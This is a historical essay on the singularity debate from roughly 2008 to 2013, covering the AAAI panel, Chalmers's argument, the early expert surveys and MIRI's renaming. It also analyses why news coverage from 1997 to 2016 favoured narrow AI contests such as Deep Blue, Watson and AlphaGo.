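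Jeff Hawkins of Numenta gave the most useful answer of the ten. He expected machines more intelligent than people, perhaps quite soon, but no runaway growth in their intelligence. He said that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, and that exponential growth always uses up some resource. Both are direct objections to Good's feedback loop. Much of the rest of the issue was about whether a machine could be conscious and whether people could upload their minds. Zorpette called the conscious machine the idea central to every version of the singularity, but Good's argument doesn't require one, because a machine could design better machines without being conscious. Many of *Spectrum*'s sceptics were responding to Kurzweil's promise of eternal life rather than to Good's argument.

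### The AAAI panel

In 2008, AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs. Among them were Andrew Ng; Tom Mitchell, who had written a standard textbook on machine learning; and Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's self-driving car team. Nobody from the Singularity Institute sat on the panel, and neither did Goertzel, Kurzweil or Vinge. After months of email and phone calls, 19 members met at Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009.

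The chairs liked the parallel with the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where molecular biologists discussed the safety of recombinant DNA, but they didn't claim the same urgency. The biologists had needed rules for a technique that already worked, whereas the chairs wrote that AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

The chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), came out in August. It described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Horvitz and Selman associated the singularity mainly with Kurzweil, and cited his book and forthcoming film as examples of growing public excitement. The group that had studied these fears suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why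 scientists felt comfortable.

The reassurance came after The New York Times had already covered the panel in July, under the alarming headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

The panel did want more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems, to minimize unexpected outcomes. Verification means checking, ideally by proof, that a program will stay within certain limits in any situation. Someone who feared an intelligence explosion would have asked for much the same research. Other panel members worried about privacy, machines that can't explain their reasoning, and malware that learns about its victims, though the chairs knew of no such malware at the time.

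Horvitz and Selman gave almost no reasons for the scepticism. AAAI had asked the panel to consider the "nature and timing" of future successes, but the interim report contains no dates or probabilities. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better, partly to help estimate how likely one was. It seems premature to tell the public that an event is unlikely before defining it. The field's slow progress was a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's dates, but it doesn't help much to predict what would happen after human-level AI. AAAI's page on the panel still links only to the chairs' report, some briefing slides and the newspaper article, so the full report may never have appeared.

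Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, admits in *What about the Singularity?*, an undated web page, that on some days the technologies he works with "scare the daylights out of me". He imagines that his laboratory finishes a human-level AI around noon one Friday and goes off to celebrate without shutting down the computers. He puts electronic speeds at six to eight orders of magnitude above the brain's. Even at the low end, the machine would do nearly 8,000 years of thinking by nine o'clock on Monday morning.

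### Chalmers's argument

The Singularity Institute invited David Chalmers, well known for his work on consciousness, to speak at its 2009 Summit. He turned the talk into an article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, where he wrote that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had not taken the great interest in the singularity that one might expect. He suspected that its speculative flavour put them off.

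A footnote lists the exceptions: four academics who had discussed the subject in print (Bostrom, Hanson, Hofstadter and Moravec), Hofstadter's two symposia, and the activities of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It doesn't mention the AAAI panel, in which some of the country's leading AI researchers had spent a weekend on such questions. Academics had therefore not ignored these questions completely, but the panel's short report contained no arguments, so a philosopher could make little use of it.

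Chalmers set the argument out in premises so that opponents would have to say exactly where they disagreed. In it, "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" means one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" means a superintelligence.

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
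4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to create them. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is far more cautious than Kurzweil's. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

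He gave two arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds but isn't extendible, because better ways of conceiving don't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy wouldn't be more intelligent than the original. Programs and learning algorithms are usually extendible.

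The third premise is Good's, and Chalmers identified the assumption it depends on, which he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designers. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designers.

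Chalmers argued that small differences in ability can make a huge difference to what gets designed. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing of importance. This is thin evidence for a claim about machines many generations ahead, and Chalmers didn't claim to have proved the thesis. Still, he thought diminishing returns were a less likely obstacle than a lack of motivation in people or machines. He asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might ban such work. They thought it wouldn't, because a ban would make it more likely that a foreign power would succeed first.

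### Twenty-six commentaries

The article received the academic discussion that Chalmers had found missing. Uziel Awret, the guest editor of a special issue on the article, recalls in *Introduction* (2012) that he and Chalmers planned the issue at a party at the end of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. Awret received enough commentaries for two issues, some invited and some unsolicited.

Chalmers sorted the 26 commentaries roughly by attitude. Four endorsed a singularity wholeheartedly, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were completely sceptical. People who write a commentary on the singularity usually find the idea interesting, which may explain why this verdict looks so different from that of the AAAI panel. Six of the eight AI researchers who contributed were favourable, including Kurzweil, Goertzel, Hutter and Schmidhuber. None of the eight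 had been on the AAAI panel.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, argued that an endless chain of better machines needn't lead to superintelligence if the improvements keep shrinking. Chalmers replied that his argument already required every step to be at least a certain size. That answers the formal point but makes his argument depend entirely on the proportionality thesis, which guarantees the size of the steps. His second reply, which I. J. Good's critics should probably take more seriously, was that even if intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level, a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would come close to a superintelligence.

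Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Nick Bostrom, both sympathetic to the idea, found a problem with the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone wondering about it would be living on one of those planets, so the fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't show that it was easy. Shulman and Bostrom thought there was other evidence, such as the separate evolution of considerable intelligence in octopuses. Chalmers largely accepted the problem and treated the evolutionary argument as secondary to the one from brain simulation.

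Selmer Bringsjord, who worked on formal logic, used the theory of computation to argue that an ordinary computer can't create a machine of a more powerful computational class, and that superintelligence would need such a machine. Chalmers answered that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which would leave plenty of room in it for something more intelligent than Einstein. This answer seems decisive unless Bringsjord can show that people are already near the limit of the intelligence possible within their class.

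*The Singularity, Again* recounts another objection, which the philosopher Ned Block raised in a discussion among philosophers. He suggested that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. Chalmers had anticipated this in the original article. His argument works with any single ability that improves itself, such as programming, as long as the abilities people care about tend to rise with it. He acknowledged that it is an open question whether skill at science or diplomacy would rise with skill at programming.

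Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Awret's summary suggests that Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, came close when he argued that gains in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the ability to design. In his reply, Chalmers discussed Aleksander's other points but not this one.

A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks pointed out that Good's reasoning also seems to apply to teaching. A superteacher could teach even better teachers, who could teach better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better, and because every pupil has a human brain. Designing machines may well be different, but the difference has to come from facts about machines, since the two arguments have the same form.

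McDermott thought environmental disaster was a more important subject, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said the same of people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

### Paul Allen's complexity brake

The best-known attack of these years was on Kurzweil. In October 2011 Paul Allen, who had co-founded Microsoft and paid for a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day. Their objection was to 2045:

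1. Faster computers aren't enough. A singularity also needs software as capable as a human mind.
2. To write that software, people first need a detailed scientific understanding of how the brain produces thought.
3. The deeper scientists go into a complicated natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for each further step. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".
4. Understanding of the brain will therefore not speed up in step with computer chips.

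They expected people at the end of the century to be still wondering whether the singularity was near.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within days. He compared his law to the gas laws, which predict how a gas behaves even though the path of each molecule is unpredictable. He repeated his argument from the small size of the genome. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

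The planning problem is a striking example, but in 1988 mathematicians already knew exactly what a solution looked like and needed only to find it faster. Allen and Greaves were discussing a program that nobody knew how to specify. But they and Kurzweil both put great weight on brain science. Researchers developed language models by another route, so the complexity brake did not stop AI, however real it is in neuroscience.

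Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that prominent debates about the future of AI are philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, more than disputes about the technologies themselves. This fits the Allen exchange fairly well. Neither side disputed the data on computer chips. Kurzweil reasoned mainly from the long run of exponential growth in technology, and Allen and Greaves from the persistent difficulty of science.

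The argument continued in 2012 in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume of essays from the academic publisher Springer. Its editors followed many of the chapters with a short critical reply, and gave one part of the book to sceptics. The forecaster Theodore Modis argued there that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. The two are hard to tell apart at first, because growth on the standard S-curve still has 99% of its exponential rate when it has reached 1% of its ceiling. Kurzweil and Vinge each replied to Modis. Bringsjord and two co-authors argued that belief in the Singularity rests on faith. Bringsjord, Goertzel, Hanson and Yampolskiy had also contributed to Chalmers's symposium, so some of the growth in the academic literature came from the same people writing again.

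### What the early surveys measured

In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the AGI-09 conference about when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, doing the schoolwork of a third-grader, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize and surpassing people altogether. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040. The respondents disagreed strongly about the dates, and even about the order of the milestones. Although they were short of money, they also doubted that huge additional funding would help much, especially if it went to only a few approaches.

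A poll of 21 people at a conference on building general AI probably underrepresented those who thought the goal was centuries away, because they were less likely to attend.

Müller and Bostrom tried to reach further in 2012 and 2013, with four groups. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and then give the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of such a machine. These were the median answers:

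| Group | Answered | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences at Oxford | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four groups | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

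People tend to quote the combined median date of 2040, which is also the AGI group's median. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The AGI group supplied 42% of the answers because its members were the most willing to reply.

Only 29 of the 100 most cited authors answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, though this group looks like the best sample of the mainstream. About 15 of the 29 gave a year no later than 2050 for even odds of human-level AI. Depending on how the other 71 would have answered, between 15 and 86 of the 100 held that view, and the survey alone can't narrow the range. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, declined to take part and let Müller and Bostrom print his reason, that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. His refusal suggests that the dates were probably too early, because people who think a question is silly tend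 not to answer it. But a busy researcher who expected human-level AI in 2035 could have ignored the email too. Nobody surveyed a large sample of authors from the leading machine learning conferences until 2016.

Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that, once high-level machine intelligence existed, machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions within two years, and within thirty. The median answers across all four groups were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. Among the most cited authors, they were 5% and 50%. The respondents mostly thought human-level AI was coming, quite possibly within their students' careers, but few expected a sudden intelligence explosion, which the AAAI panel had also doubted.

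### The Singularity Institute drops the word

In 2012, Singularity Institute staff told supporters online about a potential donor who had found the Institute's website and sent its short summary to an AI researcher to ask whether its people were serious. The researcher, who had apparently read no further than the word "Singularity", replied with a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves. The summary contained nothing about accelerating change, and most of the Institute's researchers had no firm view on Moore's law.

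The staff blamed the success of *The Singularity Is Near*, which had made accelerating change the usual meaning of "Singularity". A friend in Britain had stopped using the word when he talked about the risks of AI, because people he knew found that kind of singularity "a bit mental". The staff asked whether the Institute should change its name, and suggested "The Center for AI Safety" and "The I. J. Good Institute", among others. One supporter had seen a distinguished academic dismiss the Institute because of its name alone. Another pointed out that all of this was anecdotal. Others said that the word also attracted clever people who liked strange ideas, and that the Institute would lose them if it changed its name.

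The people who told these stories had reason to blame academics' indifference on a bad name rather than a bad argument. But it is easy to believe that the researcher made this mistake, since the AAAI panel had also treated Kurzweil as the idea's main spokesman.

The Singularity Institute's staff wrote in 2012 that they would almost certainly keep the name for at least another year, but on 30 January 2013 the Institute announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It explained that when Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit in December 2012, the Institute had agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two organisations. The announcement doesn't mention Kurzweil or the reputation of the word "Singularity".

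Reputation affected the choice of the new name. In the Institute's market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", so the Institute picked a bland name, citing the Stanford AI Laboratory as a model. The sale of the Summit explains the timing of the change, and the discussion in 2012 had prepared the staff for it.

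## Why news coverage followed narrow AI, 1997 to 2016

While the Singularity Institute's staff worried about how their name sounded to researchers, most newspaper readers knew AI as a chess computer, a quiz-show contestant, a network that recognised cats or a program that played Go. All four systems were narrow and came from very large companies. IBM built Deep Blue and Watson, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind built the other two. Narrow systems got coverage partly because they worked and general ones didn't exist. But that doesn't explain why these four became famous when other narrow systems that worked just as well did not, or why newspapers covered a few projects on general intelligence that had no results.

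### What editors look for

In 1965 the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge used Norwegian newspapers' coverage of foreign crises to develop a list of twelve properties, now called news values, that make an event more likely to become news. An event has a better chance if it unfolds between one edition and the next, has a clear meaning, surprises people or involves somebody famous. Strength in one property can make up for weakness in another. In 2001 Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill checked the list against British newspapers and proposed a revised one that included celebrity and entertainment as separate values.

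A match between a machine and a champion meets most of the usual criteria for a newsworthy story. Editors know the date in advance, the result fits in a headline, nobody knows who will win, and one of the players is already famous. A typical paper at an AGI conference had none of these features. It might describe how an ideal agent would behave if it could rewrite its own code, which gave reporters no scheduled event or result to cover.

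News values can explain almost any story after it has appeared, since most stories have at least one. They are more useful for predicting what newspapers will miss, so the famous cases need to be compared with similar events that got little attention.

### Deep Blue, May 1997

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in New York. It examined about 200 million positions a second. *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (Korf, 1997) describes its main method as alpha-beta minimax search. The program tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. It scores each final position and assumes that both sides will choose whatever is best for them. The alpha-beta part saves work. If one move guarantees a score of 3, and the first reply to another move brings the score down to 1, the program can drop the second move without looking at the other replies.

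The scoring rules came partly from grandmasters. In *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a New York Times article, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin explains that the machine kept opening a line for its rook by exchanging pawns too early. Its scoring rules needed to reward having the rook in place before the line opened. This kind of knowledge has no use outside chess, although according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the underlying hardware helped supercomputers search for new drugs and assess financial risk.

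IBM staged the match itself, with a prize fund of $1.1 million. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes a press room for 90 people that had to be moved when the number of accredited press passed 300. IBM estimated that the previous year's match, which Kasparov won, had brought it more than $250 million of free favourable advertising, over 200 times the prize fund for the rematch. When Deep Blue won the second game, IBM's share price rose by more than $4. The company also carried the games live on its website, which set a record for an online event, according to History of Information's *Kasparov Loses to Deep Blue*.

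The machine stayed famous for years. HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000) reports over 5,000 print mentions in three years, or four to five a day. It also quotes an IBM manager calling the computer "an overnight celebrity", so the count may well be IBM's own.

Newsweek called its cover story on Deep Blue's 1997 chess match "The Brain's Last Stand". In the New York Times, Weber (1997) wrote in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* that Deep Blue had "unseated humanity", though only as a chess player and "at least temporarily". He also quoted Lev Alburt, a former American champion, dismissing the match as a show. Computer scientists were calmer about what the result meant for intelligence in general. Lake (1997), at the University of Alberta, didn't think a computer like HAL in *2001* was close. Drew McDermott of Yale wrote in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that there were "no big breakthroughs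 on the horizon".

### Watson, February 2011

For its next public contest, IBM chose *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz full of puns and obscure facts. In episodes broadcast from 14 to 16 February 2011, IBM's Watson system beat two of the show's most successful players, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. IBM and the producers had recorded the games a month earlier at IBM's research laboratory.

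Watson had no internet connection. It searched about 200 million stored pages for possible answers to a clue. Many programs then scored each candidate, for instance on whether it was the right kind of thing or whether the dates fitted. Watson combined the scores into an estimate of how likely each answer was to be right, and buzzed only if the highest estimate passed a threshold. It dealt with a far wider range of subjects than Deep Blue, but always by matching a short clue to a name or phrase.

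Watson's limits showed at the end of the first game, when every contestant has to answer. The category was U.S. cities, and the clue described a city whose two main airports have names from the Second World War. Watson answered Toronto, but the correct answer was Chicago.

John Markoff reported in the New York Times that IBM saw the result as a big step towards machines that would understand people and perhaps replace some of them. The company almost immediately proposed using Watson in medicine, and reporters wrote about that too. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) quotes a 2013 Times article reporting that Watson's technology had moved on from the quiz to helping doctors with diagnoses at the Cleveland Clinic. Medicine turned out to be much harder than *Jeopardy!*, and in 2022 IBM sold off much of its Watson health business.

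### The cat network, June 2012

A team that included Jeff Dean of Google and Andrew Ng of Stanford trained Google's cat network, a neural network running on 16,000 processor cores, on ten million still images from YouTube videos. The images were unlabeled. The network learned to encode each image so that it could reconstruct the original, and some of its units came to respond to patterns that recur in many images. One unit responded strongly to human faces, and another to cats.

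After further training on labelled pictures, the network picked the right category out of about 20,000 nearly 16% of the time, a big improvement on earlier systems.

The team had put its paper online in December 2011. It became news six months later, the week the team presented it at a conference, when Google published a blog post and the New York Times ran an article by Markoff headed "How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000". Markoff described the project as a simulation of the human brain, and Google's post also used the phrase "brain simulations". Dean said that the network had "basically invented the concept of a cat". Ng was more careful, and told Markoff that researchers probably didn't have the right algorithm yet.

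### AlphaGo, March 2016

Deep Blue's method had not worked for Go, because a player usually has a couple of hundred possible moves and nobody could write a good rule for scoring a position. AlphaGo instead used two trained neural networks. One, trained on about 30 million positions from strong players' games and then on games against itself, suggested promising moves, while the other estimated who was likely to win. A search program used both to look ahead.

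DeepMind announced AlphaGo in the journal *Nature* in January 2016 and reported that it had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. It was to play Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in Seoul in March for a million dollars, so reporters had weeks to prepare. AlphaGo won four games to one in a match shown live on YouTube.

General intelligence was a bigger part of the AlphaGo story than of the other three, because DeepMind said openly that it was trying to build it. Many reports repeated the company's aim of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. DeepMind argued that AlphaGo's learning methods would transfer to other problems, whereas people had tuned much of Deep Blue by hand. But AlphaGo itself could only play Go, and Demis Hassabis told interviewers that human-level AI was still decades away.

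### Contests, publicity and having something to show

Two less famous results help separate the possible causes. In August 1997, three months after Deep Blue's victory, the program Logistello beat the world Othello champion, Takeshi Murakami, six games to none. In autumn 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest, which led companies to spend heavily on such networks.

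| Event | Contest with a winner | Human champion | Company publicity | General news coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, May 1997 | Yes | Yes | Very heavy | Very heavy |
| Logistello, August 1997 | Yes | Yes | Little | Slight |
| Watson, February 2011 | Yes | Yes | Very heavy | Very heavy |
| Google's cat network, June 2012 | No | No | Blog post and interviews | Heavy |
| Toronto network, autumn 2012 | Yes | No | Little | Slight |
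| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Yes | Yes | Heavy | Very heavy |

The last two columns are rough judgements, and six hand-picked events can't prove much, but a contest clearly wasn't enough to attract coverage. The two results from 2012 are the best comparison because both involved neural networks recognising images. The Toronto team's result had a date, a winner and a huge margin, and it mattered more to the field. Google's had none of these but got the headlines. Google's name and press office must have helped, but cats are also much more fun to read about than an error rate. Logistello is a weaker comparison, since far fewer readers care about Othello than about chess.

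Reporters' habits also favoured companies. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) counted how often 114 news outlets mentioned, between 1980 and 2019, the 150 most cited academic AI researchers in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% with ties to industry got 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the researchers in each country had no mentions. One British technology journalist estimated getting at least one email about AI a day. Others admitted reusing quotes from press releases or rival articles, so a researcher who appears once will probably appear again.

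The figures don't prove that a company job leads to press attention. Companies were hiring prominent academics, so the attention may sometimes have come before the job. The count also goes back to 1980, so some of the mentions presumably date from before the researcher had any link to a company.

Having nothing to demonstrate made it harder for general intelligence projects to get news coverage, but some managed it. The New York Times covered Jeff Hawkins's announcement of Numenta in 2005 because he had already invented the PalmPilot. The Human Brain Project made news in 2013 with the promise of up to a billion euros. Ben Goertzel and his colleagues had no demonstration, famous founder or comparable funding.

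### A solved problem stops counting as AI

Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) define the "AI effect" in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* as the tendency to stop calling something AI once it works and is commonplace. Douglas Hofstadter's view of chess changed in a similar way. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

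Hofstadter's prediction was wrong. If a machine can play superb chess and do nothing else, then chess is a poor test of general intelligence, and it makes sense to stop using it as one. People who build AI often complain that this is moving the goalposts. Their complaint is fairer when people conclude that the machine's builders achieved nothing.

Because of the AI effect, each success is news only briefly. A machine can beat the world chess champion for the first time only once, and afterwards people see a chess program as ordinary software. The next big story needs a task that people still think of as human, which may be partly why the contests moved from chess to a quiz and then to Go.

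Korf noticed that IBM's website said Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. IBM seemed to mean that the machine didn't imitate human thought. Korf replied that searching ahead and scoring positions is among the oldest techniques in AI, and that computer chess is older than the term "artificial intelligence". He suspected that IBM was avoiding a term with a bad reputation. Since about 1960, AI researchers had kept promising a computer world champion within ten years. IBM gave some credit to expert systems instead, because the program stored opening moves, but Korf considered those a plain table.

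Korf thought the same thing was happening across the field. Researchers in successful branches such as speech recognition and computer vision set up their own conferences and stopped calling themselves AI researchers. This left the failed branches and the new, unproven ones under the name AI.

Reporters may have shared IBM's wariness, but they still used the term. A Times article that Fast and Horvitz quote reported that, on the eve of the rematch, pundits were calling it a milestone in the "inexorable advance of artificial intelligence". The episode is good evidence that IBM's publicists remembered the failed promises, but not that editors did.

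### What the content analyses counted

Of the four main studies of AI coverage, the one by Fast and Horvitz spans the longest period. They collected more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and May 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for relevance to AI and for optimism, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it mentioned. A hope or fear counted as present if even one worker marked it. When the researchers checked this rule on concerns about military uses of AI, they found that about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern.

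The share of Times articles that mentioned AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. Complaints about lack of progress peaked in 1988, at the start of the second AI winter. The share of AI articles that raised fears of losing control of AI was more than three times as high in the last years studied as in the 1980s. Chess was prominent among the subjects linked to AI in the late 1990s, as were driverless vehicles and "doomsday" after 2010.

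Watson, the cat network and AlphaGo cannot have started the steep rise in late 2009, because they all came later. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel at Asilomar, which Horvitz had co-chaired. Neither explanation is very convincing by itself, since the effect of one front-page story fades quickly and few newspaper readers had heard of neural networks in 2009.

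Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, took a sample of 399 articles that mentioned "artificial intelligence" in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Three trained students coded them. Business was the main topic in about 35% of the articles, and science and technology in about 24%. People from companies appeared as sources in 64.7%, and scientists in 29.1%. The coders classed 61.2% as "episodic", meaning that the article was about a particular event or example rather than a general trend. (The researchers say they drew the sample from 2,485 articles, but their figures for the five papers add up to 2,211. The difference is exactly the number from the Los Angeles Times, so they may have counted that paper twice.)

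These percentages mostly describe the years after AlphaGo, since the yearly figures imply that 265 of the 399 articles date from 2017 and 2018, and only six from 2011, the year of Watson's victory. Chuan and colleagues also found that scientific and research institutions supplied more of the sources between 2009 and 2012 than later. Reporters may therefore have relied less on companies when Watson and the cat network made news, but the sample includes only 25 articles from those four years.

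Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used a computer program to sort 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. The program put articles that shared distinctive words into 14 groups, which the researchers named. Two people classified 210 of the articles by hand and agreed with the program in 90% of cases.

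"Robots in Culture" was the largest group, with 691 articles. It includes novels, art and general talk about robots in society. Research came second, with 564. "A.I. & Games" had 100, about 3% of the total, even though it included both chess and Go. Contests produced the biggest stories, but they were a small part of AI coverage, at least in these four outlets. According to Nguyen and Hekman, the press treated AI mainly as a research subject or a cultural idea until about 2013, and coverage of practical uses came later.

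*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements or other initiatives from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry supplied about a third of the sources, nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. This is strong evidence that companies set the agenda, but only for British coverage after AlphaGo.

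Other studies mainly measured topics and tone, and tone doesn't show why an editor chose a subject. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) summarises two of these studies. Sun and colleagues found fourteen topics in four newspapers between 1977 and 2019, and very little from ordinary citizens. Garvey and Maskal found mostly positive reporting between 1956 and 2018. A University of Delaware thesis, *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), also found mostly positive coverage in three newspapers and a cable channel, although runaway science was one of the two most common themes.

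The studies provide decent evidence that company publicity and company sources helped focus coverage on narrow AI, mainly at the end of the period and just after it. The high share of episodic articles fits the theory that editors prefer events, but a report on a conference about superintelligence would be episodic too. Complaints about lack of progress peaked in 1988, which shows that the Times knew about the failed promises, but not that anyone turned down a story because of them.

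The studies can't test the claim that general intelligence research had no results to report, because they covered only published articles. A test would need the story ideas that editors rejected, or a list of AI results from each year to compare with the coverage. The AI effect is even harder to test this way. All four of the main studies looked for articles about AI, and those that describe their search used keywords, so a story about speech recognition that didn't call it AI would be missing from the data. None of the studies sorted articles by whether the system was narrow or general. Fast and Horvitz came closest, with categories for good and bad outcomes of a singularity, but they don't discuss a trend in either.

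### The Singularity as a story about people

The New York Times published a long feature about Singularity University in June 2010, the year after it opened. The reporter, Ashlee Vance, began with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin attending through a wheeled robot that showed his face on a screen. The audience had paid $15,000 each for a nine-day course. Much of the article is about who believes in the Singularity, how rich they are and what they hope to get from it. One critic described the Singularity as wealthy people building a lifeboat and leaving the ship.

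Time's cover story followed in February 2011, under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Lev Grossman opened it with Ray Kurzweil at 17, playing a piece of music composed by a computer on a television game show. By coincidence, Watson competed on a game show the week the issue was on sale. Grossman described Kurzweil's diet of pills and the crowd at a Singularity Summit, but he also quoted Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines and told readers to take the idea seriously as a hypothesis. The headline gave the Singularity the date an editor needed, but it changed what the date meant, since Kurzweil had calculated 2045 from the price of computing power, not from progress in extending life.

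Both features fit the idea that reporters covered the Singularity as a story about people and their beliefs, and narrow systems as technology news. A practical reason is that a reporter in 2011 couldn't check what would happen in 2045 but could check how many pills Kurzweil took, what a course cost and who was in the room. A reporter covering Watson could use its score to check how well the system performed.

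The division isn't clean, though. The Times covered the 2009 Asilomar panel as straight news about a meeting of experts and a worry about machines. Markoff wrote that story and the ones about Watson and the cat network, so at least one Times reporter covered both subjects. Reports on narrow systems also paid close attention to personalities. During the Deep Blue match the commentators studied Kasparov's face, and Schaeffer and Plaat explain that he put his watch back on when he considered a game over. Nobody has counted enough Singularity articles to say how typical the two famous features were.

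In later coverage, Chuan and colleagues found that articles mainly about threats from AI tended to discuss society and broad trends, and that reporting was vaguer about risks such as a threat to human existence than about privacy or lost jobs. But only 34 articles were mainly about threats.

### Did the press turn narrow systems into minds?

Schaeffer and Plaat thought reporters had inflated Deep Blue's chess match against Kasparov into a test of human dominance and created "the false image of a technological monster". They agreed that Deep Blue's win was a milestone, but thought it small next to the practical problems that AI researchers were trying to solve. If they were right, reporters wrote about a chess machine as though it were a general mind, so it is misleading to say that the press ignored general intelligence.

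The reports often describe machines in human terms. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* calls a software fault "a kind of computer hallucination" and concludes that the machine evidently understands some of what grandmasters understand. But the engineers talked this way too. In the same article, Joe Hoane of IBM says that Deep Blue "was thinking there was an extra queen". Google's own publicity used the phrase about brain simulations.

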